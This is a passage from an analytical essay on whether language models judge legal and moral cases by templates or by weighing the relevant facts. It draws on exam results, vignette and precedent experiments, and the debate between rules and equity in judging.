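The pass mark was 50. The examiners' first impression was that the better texts were valid judgments, but they changed their minds after reading more closely. They described Claude's text as "a patchwork of mismatched fragments" and found that GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case". Much of the factual material came straight from the exam paper, and the earlier rulings that GPT-4.1 cited were irrelevant or misapplied.

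One would expect a template to produce a convincing form around content that doesn't fit, but the search system could also explain this. It looked for similar vocabulary and sometimes returned provisions from entirely different statutes. A model that builds such a provision into its judgment is following the prompt too readily, which is nearly the opposite of reciting a fixed answer. The examiners also knew they were marking AI-written work, although they said this did not affect their marks.

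Karp and colleagues give conflicting accounts of an error that would otherwise have been a clear sign of a template. In their discussion of limitations, they report that the case called for a single adjudicator and all three models named a panel of three. But in their summary of the examiners' comments on Claude, they describe the reverse, a single adjudicator where there should have been three. The error is therefore weak evidence of a template.

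As a marker, GPT-4o gave each model 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, while the examiners gave each of them 0. Both sets of marks are uniform, so uniformity alone can't show which marker read the judgments properly. The totals are more informative, because the examiners' totals for the best and worst texts differed by 29 points and GPT-4o's by 5. Three texts are a small sample, but GPT-4o seems to have rewarded their shared legal style and missed most of the differences between them.

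### What prior exposure proves

The critics' first premise, that the model has seen the case, is often easy to accept. A model is surely more likely to have seen famous puzzles, trolley dilemmas and the loaded dice than most other material. But UAB Reporter overstates the point when it claims that language models have "essentially memorized the entire internet", as the SynAnchors questions show.

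Even if a model saw an answer in training, it did not necessarily recall that answer when responding. A student who has seen a proof of Pythagoras' theorem may be able to prove it unaided, and may have learned how by seeing that proof. Showing recall requires evidence that the model performs better on items it could have seen than on new items of the same difficulty.

The Polish exam contains a rough version of that comparison. Before the written part, candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions on the law. Karp and colleagues tested the models on the 2025 questions and on 249 public questions from earlier years, which could have been in the training data. Without any search system, the results were:

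| Model | Earlier exams | 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5% | 64.0% |
| Bielik | 65.9% | 64.0% |

The average fell by only about 4 points. With 50 questions, each 2025 score has a standard error of more than 6 points, and the examiners indicated that the exams differed in difficulty, so the fall may have nothing to do with memory. Recall may have contributed a little, but remembering answers to the old questions could not explain why most of the models' success carried over to the new ones.

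GPT-4.1's score fell further, from 88.4% to 74.0%, when it used the search system that Karp and colleagues had entered for the exam. They had chosen that system because it did best on the earlier questions, so part of the fall may come from their fitting to old exams. Someone comparing scores on old and new questions would wrongly attribute that part to the model's memory.

### When using a learned pattern is competence

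Human experts rely on learned patterns too. A doctor can recognise chickenpox at a glance without reasoning from first principles, and people still trust the diagnosis. The Polish examiners expected candidates to know the standard form of a judgment, and they marked Bielik down for departing from it. Courts value an experienced judge largely because she has seen hundreds of shoplifters and knows what usually happens to them.

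So the critics need more than evidence that a model uses a pattern. Unlike someone applying a template, the doctor checks that her diagnosis fits, and would reconsider if the patient had just walked through nettles.

Ordinary cases rarely reveal whether a model makes such a check. Suppose a model always gives the standard answer, which is right for 95% of shoplifters. Another model checks each case and is right 97% of the time, on usual and unusual cases alike. It would take about 1,500 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A handful of cases would be enough if they all came from the unusual 5%, because the first model gets every one of those wrong. A few altered puzzles can therefore be more informative than a large benchmark of ordinary ones.

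A model might also respond to some details of a case and not others. It might distinguish a repeat shoplifter from a first offender, because both are common in its training data, but give no weight to the shoplifter carrying a knife. It would then be competent in handling prior offences but following a template in ignoring the knife. People have such gaps too, like the professionals in Englich's experiment who recognised strong defence arguments but didn't use them.

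For the shoplifter, the critics' argument therefore depends on its last step, not on whether the model read about the dice. If the model gives a first-time thief an appropriately lighter sentence, we have no more reason to criticise it for learning from thousands of earlier cases than we would have to criticise a judge for doing the same.

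## Whether models respond to the case details that matter

Several studies have changed the relevant facts of a case and recorded how language models' answers changed, though they used moral dilemmas, house rules and refund requests rather than cases of shoplifting. Few of the models tested give the same answer regardless of the facts, but many give a fact too little weight in one case and far too much in another.

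A judge has to notice a relevant fact and let it change the verdict by the right amount. Most of the studies measure only one of these, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

### Noticing what matters

Written test cases usually point the reader to much of what matters. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) note in *Discerning What Matters* that moral vignettes leave out irrelevant details and describe the rest with words like "steal" or "save". The researchers ran two experiments to test how models perform with and without this help.

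Six models, all now several generations old, answered five questions about each case. They listed the morally relevant features, gave them weights adding up to 100, explained why each feature mattered, reached an overall judgement, and said what else they would want to know. People recruited online answered the same questions. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

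The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. The second used 12 new ones, based on unpublished everyday stories, with the relevant features placed among irrelevant details and the morally loaded language taken out. From the comparisons, the researchers estimated the log-odds that an assessor would prefer each model's answer to the human one. For the question about relevant features, these correspond to the following probabilities:

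| Model | Preferred to people, published cases | Preferred to people, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions. On the new cases, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant features, and two of those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did worse at weighting them.

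The differences are modest, since 50% would mean that a model and the people were equally good, though Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal". The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case but used each model's first answer. Both experiments did this, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. One possible explanation is that the first experiment used published vignettes, which could have been in the models' training data.

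The assessors' ratings are a rough measure of moral skill. About 73% of the assessors of each pair sided with the majority, compared with about 64% if eight or nine people had chosen by tossing coins. Professional philosophers, who also answered the new cases, scored no better than the other people. Either their training doesn't help with such cases or the ratings didn't detect its effect.

None of the models did significantly worse than people at reaching a conclusion, even those that were worse at finding the relevant features. But the question was only who best combined "their various reasons" into a clear conclusion, and an answer can do that well while leaving out the fact that should have decided the case.

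### Why a later test was more encouraging

MORPH-1K, the 2026 study of eight newer models described earlier, involved some of the same researchers. Its conclusion is more optimistic because the models' lists of relevant features stayed similar when Kilov and colleagues added distractions.

The number of features on the lists did change significantly for most combinations of model and distraction. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items. They concede that their similarity score may be too coarse to detect a real change in content.

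A rough calculation supports that concern. The score finds the closest match for each feature on one list among the features on the other, then averages over the features. Suppose a model lists ten features for the original case and loses one of them in the distracting version. If the other nine have matches of 0.87 and the lost one's closest match is only 0.61, about the level for unrelated cases, the average is

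(9 × 0.87 + 0.61) / 10 ≈ 0.84

The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, so a list could lose the one fact that decides the case and still look stable. The score does detect severe failures. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored at or below the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of distraction.

The choice of cases may explain much of the difference between the two studies. To build MORPH-1K, the researchers scored candidate cases with a dictionary of moral words, rejected those that scored too low, and favoured the clearest examples. The 2025 experiment used cases with morally loaded language removed. It is easier to recognise a betrayal when the text uses the word "betrayed" than when nobody has named it. The newer models may also be better, but the two studies can't show by how much, because one measured how good the lists were and the other measured how little they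 changed.

### How far added details move a verdict

Neither of these studies changed a relevant fact to see whether the verdict would change too. Sauter and Schirmer did this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas in which one of two possible actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent further deaths and crimes. Another mentions a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In a third, the hostages are "your family".

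The researchers put each version to each model 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the two actions. An answer that depended only on the position of an option, like GPT-3.5's political views, would therefore have averaged out. They then measured how much each added detail raised the share of answers that broke the rule, in percentage points:

| | Benefit made explicit | Suffering made vivid | Close relation affected |
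|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open models, average | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models, average | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

(The figures for people come from 20 dilemmas, and those for models from the 108 that had all three versions.)

The models' shifts are roughly the same size as people's. If the models had a fixed answer for each dilemma, all of their figures would be close to zero. But the models responded most to an explicit benefit, while people responded most to a close relationship. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this difference is partly because they told people to go with their gut feeling, which may favour family ties over calculations of benefit.

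Part of the models' shift may also be unrelated to the content of the details. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no comparison versions with irrelevant additions. Adding explicit benefits or vivid suffering made the descriptions 10 to 12 words longer on average, while changing a stranger into a relative added only one or two. The models also shifted least in the relationship versions, as one would expect if any added text moved the answers a little.

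They also checked whether a detail shifted the models' answers most in the same dilemmas where it shifted people's answers most. The match was usually poor. Across the three kinds of detail, the correlations between the models' shifts and people's ranged from 0.03 to 0.11 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

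However, the human shifts are too noisy for this to count heavily against the models. The 132 participants each saw one of four versions of a dilemma, which leaves about 33 people per version. The standard error of a difference between two versions is then up to

√(0.25/33 + 0.25/33) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points, about as large as the average shift itself. Even a model that weighed every detail exactly as people do would probably not show a high correlation.

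### Too little and too much

Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. If a detail should shift the verdict by 10 points in each of two dilemmas, but a model shifts its verdict by 20 points in one and 0 in the other, its average shift is still the correct 10 points.

Sauter and Schirmer found both kinds of error in the 20 dilemmas that people had also answered. One dilemma was whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the consequences were spelled out, people moved moderately towards one answer, but some models went from never choosing an action to always choosing it. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some models from the GPT-4 and Claude families.

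In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three kinds of detail greatly changed people's answers but hardly affected the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training to follow instructions makes models treat an order inside the story as a constraint on their own answer. Models also tended to give too little weight to family ties, and, as noted earlier, most did not respond to a dying patient's agony.

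The over-response is easy to mistake for good judgement. A model that reverses its decision after reading about someone's anxiety has certainly not recited a fixed answer, and it would get full marks from a test that only counted whether relevant changes altered the verdict. But if one mild consideration is enough to settle the matter every time, the model isn't weighing it against anything. (The settled cases discussed earlier, where models often shifted more than people did, may be further examples.)

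Sauter and Schirmer's main results come from models with their reasoning modes switched off, but switching reasoning on did not change the results much. GPT-5.1's average shifts changed by less than 1.5 points. The largest change was in Qwen3-8B, whose response to explicit benefits fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

The researchers could, however, directly change how strongly the model responded to a detail. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on dilemmas with and without an added detail and averaged the differences. When they added a multiple of that average while the model answered new dilemmas, the detail shifted its answers more. When they subtracted a multiple, the detail shifted its answers less or even in the opposite direction. Scores on general benchmarks changed by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Developers may therefore be able to choose how strongly a model responds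 to, say, family ties. This does not prove that the intervention changes only the weight the model gives a detail, since subtracting the average difference might make the model process the text as if the detail were missing.

### How a list can stay the same while the verdict shifts

MORPH-1K found stable lists of features, while Sauter and Schirmer found shifting verdicts. These findings are compatible, partly because MORPH-1K added details that were meant to be irrelevant, and Sauter and Schirmer added details that were meant to matter. A good judge would keep the same list in the first study but would often change her verdict in the second.

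But a list can also stay the same when the verdict shifts for a bad reason. Suppose a model is deciding whether to smuggle an illegal medicine, and write the log-odds of breaking the law as

*L* = Σᵢ *wᵢxᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and *wᵢ* is the weight the feature gets. A list of relevant features reveals only the *x*'s, while the verdict also depends on the *w*'s.

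If the illegality has a weight of −2 and the patient's illness a weight of 1.6, then *L* = −0.4 and the model breaks the law 40% of the time. If a more vivid description of the same illness raises its weight to 2.4, then *L* = 0.4 and the model breaks the law 60% of the time. The model would list the illegality and the illness in both versions, so comparing the lists would show no change.

Conversely, if disobeying an order has a weight of −8, adding a reason to disobey with a weight of 1 leaves the probability of disobeying below 1%. The model could list the new reason, explain it well and still give the same verdict every time. The lawyers in Englich's experiment likewise recognised strong defence arguments without using them.

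Neither study can show how often this happens in language models, because MORPH-1K collected lists without verdicts and Sauter and Schirmer did the reverse. The 2025 experiments collected features, weights and conclusions together but never changed the facts of a case. A model's verdict may not reflect the weights it gives, even when it writes that a feature deserves 40 points out of 100.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

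It is easier to tell whether a model gives a fact any weight when researchers vary two relevant facts independently. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this with everyday rules. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs in order to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and four people come in:

| Visitor | Breaks the rule's wording | Defeats its purpose |
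|---|---|---|
| Someone with a noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Someone with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Two friends having lunch | No | No |

The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes in a flat and the shooting of wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models from 2024 rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each vignette broke the rule. They saw either published vignettes or new ones that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

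Both breaking a rule's wording and defeating its purpose affected the ratings that people and every model gave. On the new vignettes, breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 2.8 points and the models' by 2.6 to 3.5. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 2.4 to 3.2 points. A model that had only learned to answer "broke the rule" whenever a dog enters a restaurant would not have given higher ratings when the purpose was defeated.

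Although these models distinguished between cases, they rated the same case very similarly each time. The standard deviation of repeated ratings was 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, compared with 1.16 among people, even though Nunes and colleagues had chosen the temperatures that brought the models' variation closest to people's. Some models gave certain cases the same rating every time.

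The new vignettes are strong evidence against verbatim recall but weaker evidence against templates, because they kept the same four rules and changed mostly the wording and small details. For example, a guide dog became a service dog. A model could have learned from published discussions that assistance dogs are an exception to such bans, and that pattern would carry over to the new vignette.

Wording had less influence in the new vignettes than in the published ones, for people and for all four models, and nobody had predicted this. Nunes and colleagues take this agreement between people and models as a sign that the models pick up subtle differences between cases. But the difference among people was only 0.3 points and close to the usual threshold of significance (*p* = .036), so it would be risky to conclude much from the models moving in the same direction.

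A second experiment tested how far the results depended on the prompt. Four newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) rated vignettes under four sets of instructions, with the rating scale running in either direction. These changes should not have mattered, but they had statistically significant effects on the ratings. Depending on the instructions, the scale and the set of vignettes, the estimated effect of breaking the wording ranged from 1.75 to 2.72, and the effect of defeating the purpose ranged from 0.80 to 1.19. Both effects stayed well above zero throughout, so the models did respond to the relevant facts.

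Across cases, the models' average ratings also correlated strongly with people's, with a median of 0.91. That figure is less impressive than the separate effects of wording and purpose. If people give wording a weight of *w*₁ and purpose a weight of *w*₂, and the cases combine the two evenly, a judge who looks only at the wording will have a correlation with them of

*r* = *w*₁ / √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

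With weights of 3 and 2, this is 0.83. A model that ignored why the restaurant banned dogs could therefore still seem to agree closely with people.

### An instruction that should make no difference

When people judged rules in an earlier study, those who had to answer within 4 seconds relied more on a rule's purpose, and those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on its wording. Nunes and colleagues gave models the same instructions, although a model that answers with a single token does the same amount of processing whether the time given in the prompt is 4 seconds or 15.

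Instructions to answer under time pressure or to reflect had no detectable effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. When someone had broken only a rule's wording, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that they had broken the rule in 54% of cases under time pressure and 70% when told to reflect. Claude 3 Opus gave that answer in 89% and 98% of cases. In cases that defeated only the rule's purpose, however, Claude's answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's, which is hard to explain as memory of the published result. All four newer models also responded to the instruction in some way, but these effects depended much more on the prompt and the scale than the effects of wording and purpose did.

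Whether this counts as over-response depends on the task. Some prompts for the newer models described the model as a participant in a study, and a model that imitates a hurried participant is following that description. But if the model is supposed to decide whether the rule was broken, it should ignore the time pressure.

Nunes and colleagues varied how much models reasoned before answering. Most models applied the rules the same way regardless, but gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat more weight to the rules' purpose at higher reasoning settings.

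### Past cases that change the decision

In the studies so far, the details belonged to the case the model was judging. Software for deciding refunds or insurance claims may also show the model similar past cases. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the request fixed and changed only the past cases shown with it.

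In one case, a customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. Under the paraphrased policy, Steam refunds any game within 14 days of purchase if it has been played for less than 2 hours, and may use its discretion in other cases. The researchers chose 65 such close calls under nine public policies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each one in one, two or three of four tries.

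They then showed DeepSeek each request with three near-copies of it. The near-copies' facts supported either approval or denial, and their recorded decisions were all "approve", all "deny" or missing. DeepSeek approved this share of the requests:

| Recorded decisions | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
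| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with an effect of 33 points for the decisions and 21 points for the facts.

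These two effects can hide each other. A tester who used only correctly recorded cases would compare 44.1% with 28.7%, a difference of 15 points. The past cases would seem to have a mild and sensible influence because two much larger effects had partly cancelled out.

A refund desk has good reason to treat similar cases alike, so a past decision is arguably relevant. DeepSeek also followed recorded decisions much less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, with an effect of 9 points instead of 43 in the experiment that compared the two kinds of past cases. A judge who follows precedent should behave in roughly this way, although the two sets of past cases differed in more than their similarity to the request.

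But DeepSeek also followed past decisions that contradicted the policy it was given. In the Steam example, one past customer wanted a refund for in-game currency that the rules exclude, and another had lost the right to a refund under the rules because of an account ban. DeepSeek approved the new request in all six tries when the records showed these past requests as approved, and in none when they showed them as denied.

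The effect of the facts has two possible explanations. The approvable past cases may show the model what the request lacks, since 3 hours of play look worse next to three customers who played for less than 2. Or they may raise the standard the model applies, as a good essay can make the next one seem weaker. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The effect isn't just a correction of over-generous decisions, because it was about as large for requests that three human annotators agreed to approve (25 points) as for those they agreed to deny (23 points).

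Yao and colleagues deliberately chose close calls, but DeepSeek does respond to a request's own facts when they are decisive. In another of their experiments, it correctly decided all 768 clear-cut cases, half of which should have been approved.

It is harder to tell which cases are safe from this influence, because it can affect even requests that seem easy because the model answers them consistently. Without any past cases, Luna gave the same decision in all six tries on 45 of the 65 requests, but changing the recorded decisions on the past cases moved its approval rate for those 45 by 27 points.

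## When giving different cases the same answer is good judgement

Steam's refund rule gives many different requests the same answer. A customer who bought a game by accident and one who found it boring both get their money back if they are within the limits on days owned and hours played. Treating them alike isn't a failure to weigh the case, because Steam has stated which facts count, and they don't include the customer's reason.

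A language model that gives different defendants the same sentence might be following a rule that ignores some of the differences between their cases. Whether that is good judgement depends on what a court gains and loses by ignoring them.

### Like cases and predictable rulings

An old argument for uniform treatment comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which holds that justice means giving equal shares to equals and unequal shares to unequals. If two women with the same record steal the same goods and a court jails only one, the court wrongs the woman it jails, even if either sentence would have been acceptable on its own.

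This principle doesn't settle which cases are alike. The blogger benrinker, summarising the legal scholar Edward Levi, points out that whether cases are alike depends on which facts lawyers treat as legally significant. Aristotle's principle also requires treating unlike cases differently, so it counts against a judge who sentences everyone to six months.

Uniform rules also let people know in advance where they stand. Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, makes this the main argument for machine judges. He imagines a new country in which a language model called Judge.AI applies the laws. Citizens can describe something they plan to do, and the model tells them exactly how it would rule if they did it and the state prosecuted them. (Kieffaber has a commercial interest in the subject. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*,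 advertise an AI arbitrator that settles disputes for a flat $10,000.)

Predictability alone would favour the judge who gives everyone six months. Kieffaber avoids this result by requiring that people can deduce rulings from the written law, and by assuming that Judge.AI reads the law perfectly. Actual models don't meet that assumption. In Zhang and colleagues' test, even a change of layout altered some of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, and a question a citizen asks in advance could differ from the court's later file in much more than layout.

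### When ignoring real differences reduces error

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make a statistical argument for uniformity. They describe a study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average prison term was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. About half of the variance between judges came from some being harsher than others in general. The rest came mostly from judges reacting differently to particular cases, with one hard on fraud and another on robbery.

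The book measures the damage with an equation. If a judge's error is the gap between the sentence given and the right sentence, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Less noise therefore means less error, provided that bias doesn't grow. But a judge who always gives each case the correct sentence and a judge who gives every case six months both have no noise. The equation alone supports giving the same case the same answer each time, but it provides no reason to treat different cases alike.

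A judge has good reason to give different cases the same sentence when trying to tell them apart adds more error than it removes. Suppose the deserved sentences in a group of cases have mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. The judge's estimate of each is right on average but misses by a random amount with standard deviation *σ*. Giving everyone *μ* produces a mean squared error of *τ*², and following the estimates produces *σ*². The uniform sentence therefore has the smaller error whenever *σ* is larger than *τ*.

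A compromise does better than either. The sentence with the smallest expected squared error, among those that move some fraction *λ* of the way from the average to the estimate, is

*μ* + *λ*(estimate − *μ*), with *λ* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Take the two groups of four cases used earlier to compare judges, and let *σ* be 1 month. The typical errors (root mean square, in months) are then:

| Deserved sentences | Same sentence for all | Judge's own estimates | Best compromise |
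|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 and 12 months | 3.84 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5, 6, 6 and 7 months | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

In the first group, *λ* is 0.94, so the judge should follow the estimates almost completely. In the second it is 0.33, so the judge should move only a third of the way from the average toward the estimate. A careful judge who can't read small differences reliably will therefore respond to them less than their true size warrants.

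A model may be right to respond weakly to a relevant fact if it reads that fact poorly, but this defence needs evidence that it does. High consistency across repeated runs doesn't settle whether the model reads the fact well, because *σ* also includes misreadings that the model repeats on every run.

### Simple formulas and broken legs

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. In nearly all of them, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 such comparisons. The formulas did clearly better in between a third and a half of them, and the experts did clearly better in only a few.

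A formula applies the same weights every time, whereas a tired or distracted expert weighs the same facts differently on different days. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of individual clinicians, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Each formula kept the clinician's general policy but removed the inconsistency in applying it.

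Meehl's findings support ignoring most, but not all, details of a case. A formula that predicts reoffending still gives a first offender and a twelve-time offender different scores. The judge who gives everyone six months is in effect using a formula whose weights are all zero, and Meehl's comparisons give no evidence that such a formula predicts better than an expert.

Meehl also made the best-known objection to relying on a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should drop the prediction, because the broken leg decides the case even though such injuries are too rare to appear in the data and so were left out of the formula. The shoplifter's file might contain something similar, such as a message from a man threatening to hurt her child unless she stole for him.

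Defenders of formulas reply that people see broken legs everywhere. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. An expert overrides it in a share *h* of the cases where it is wrong and, by mistake, in a share *f* of the cases where it is right. The new error rate is

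*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a formula is wrong in 10% of cases, an expert who corrects 80% of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.5%. If the expert wrongly overrides 10% of the correct answers, the error rate rises to 11%, which is worse than using the formula alone. The rarer the formula's errors, the fewer correct answers the expert can override without making the results worse. If the formula is wrong in only 2% of cases, an expert who still corrects 80% of its errors makes the results worse by wrongly overriding more than about 1.6% of its correct answers.

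The broken-leg example supports overriding a rule when a fact is both rare and plainly decisive, but it gives little support to a judge who departs from the rule because a case feels special.

### Equity and the changing weight of a detail

Aristotle also made the classic case against applying rules uniformly. Laws have to be written in general terms, he says, and some cases don't fit them. Equity corrects the law in such cases. The judge should decide as the lawgiver would have if he had been there and known the facts. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

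His version of equity lets a judge depart from a law's wording to serve its purpose, but not simply to be kind. If a restaurant bans dogs to keep out noise, a judge who lets in a well-behaved service dog is following the ban's purpose. Equity in this sense doesn't help someone who wants to bring in a noisy dog because they have had a bad week.

Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy go further, arguing that a fact can count for an action in one setting and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it stops being one if I discover that you stole the book from the library. On this view, no fixed table of weights could capture good moral judgement, because the weight of each detail depends on the rest of the case.

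One reply is to add exceptions to the rule, as in "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it", but the rule can become very long. McKeever and Ridge defend a version of this reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006), arguing that general principles can specify the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. Twenty yes-or-no details give 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and in the worst case the rule needs a separate entry for each. Most combinations will never come up, and many will share an answer, but no legislature can tell in advance which ones.

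The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that people could hardly trust a particularist, who might decide on any day that a particular promise need not be kept. And if half of the disagreement among federal judges comes from their different reactions to particular cases, close attention to detail evidently doesn't lead them to the same conclusion. Some judges may see what others miss, but when two of them read the same detail in opposite ways, at least one is mistaken.

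Exam marking has a mild version of the same conflict. Detailed marking schemes bring human and AI graders closer together, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, but they limit judgement when a student gives a creative or unexpected answer. A law school can use a detailed scheme for most scripts and have a professor read those with unusual answers.

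Defenders of rules and defenders of equity both expect a judge to do more than repeat an answer. A judge who follows a rule has decided which facts to leave out and can name them, while one who applies equity has considered those facts. A model that answers from a template does neither, so these arguments justify its uniform answers only if a defensible rule would exclude the facts it ignores.

### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

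An experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, illustrates this condition. They gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions, which differed in whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic.

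Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

Thirty-one judges are too few to rule out an effect of the precedent. With about 15 judges on each side of a comparison, the standard error is up to 18 points, so a true difference of 30 points could easily go undetected. A larger experiment makes the null result more credible. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries on a similar appeal and could barely detect an effect of precedent. They estimated that it was smaller than the effects of two other things they varied, the defendant's irrelevant traits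 and a sentence anchor.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students' decisions, by contrast, followed the law and not their sympathies.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave GPT-4o the same four versions. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not. This rules out a stock answer to the appeal, because if GPT-4o had upheld the conviction whenever a prompt mentioned war crimes, changing the precedent would have made no difference.

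It may still have responded too strongly to the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a judge can reasonably give a weak precedent little weight.

### Whether the defendant's character should have mattered

GPT-4o judged better than the human judges, who let sympathy sway them, if sympathy is irrelevant to the appeal. Otherwise, it missed something that they noticed. Posner and Saran accept that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have not settled in centuries. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' behaviour shows either their fallibility or their wisdom, and that these may be the same thing.

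In a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), Posner and Saran lean towards seeing wisdom in human judges' ability to depart from rules that would lead to bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o decided nearly as students do, so unless students judge better than professionals, GPT-4o judges worse.

Experienced judges are surely better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness, but not every difference between the two groups reflects the judges' greater skill. The professionals in Englich's research became more confident in their sentences with experience but remained just as biased. The comparison with students therefore can't show that responding to sympathy is part of judicial skill without evidence that such responses lead to better decisions.

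The law's own standard mostly favours GPT-4o. Rachlinski (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, notes that judges swear to put aside their feelings towards the parties. (Juries have had more freedom. An American court remarked in 1897 that people had always considered tears "legitimate arguments before a jury".)

Another group of experiments shows why sympathy can lead a judge to the wrong ruling even by the standard of equity. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges were more willing to strike down a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime. The judges knew the ruling would apply to every inmate, so kindness to the student couldn't justify ruling differently, because men arrested for violent crimes would benefit too.

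An appeal on a point of law is similar, because the ruling guides later courts whatever the next defendant is like. Sentencing is different because a court that has upheld a conviction can often take remorse or hardship into account when choosing the punishment. It would be harder to justify a model ignoring the defendant's character there.

The judges' silence about the defendant also counts against the claim that they were applying equity. Judge Norton describes a more open practice. If the law compels a bad result, she says she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote or urging the higher court to reconsider. Bankruptcy judges also have limited power to "do equity", and a judge who openly invokes such a power gives the losing side something to appeal against.

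Posner offers a partial explanation for the silence in a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He says that courts justify their decisions in formal terms that don't always match how they reach them, and that AI models learn from those formal terms. If so, GPT-4o may have decided the way judges say they decide. Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons drive its decisions, and the experiment gives reason for the same doubt about the judges.

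Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to AI judges even if they could accurately predict a good judge's decision, because the prediction would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection is to how a machine reaches its answers, so it would apply equally to a model that gave the sympathetic defendant the right amount of leniency.

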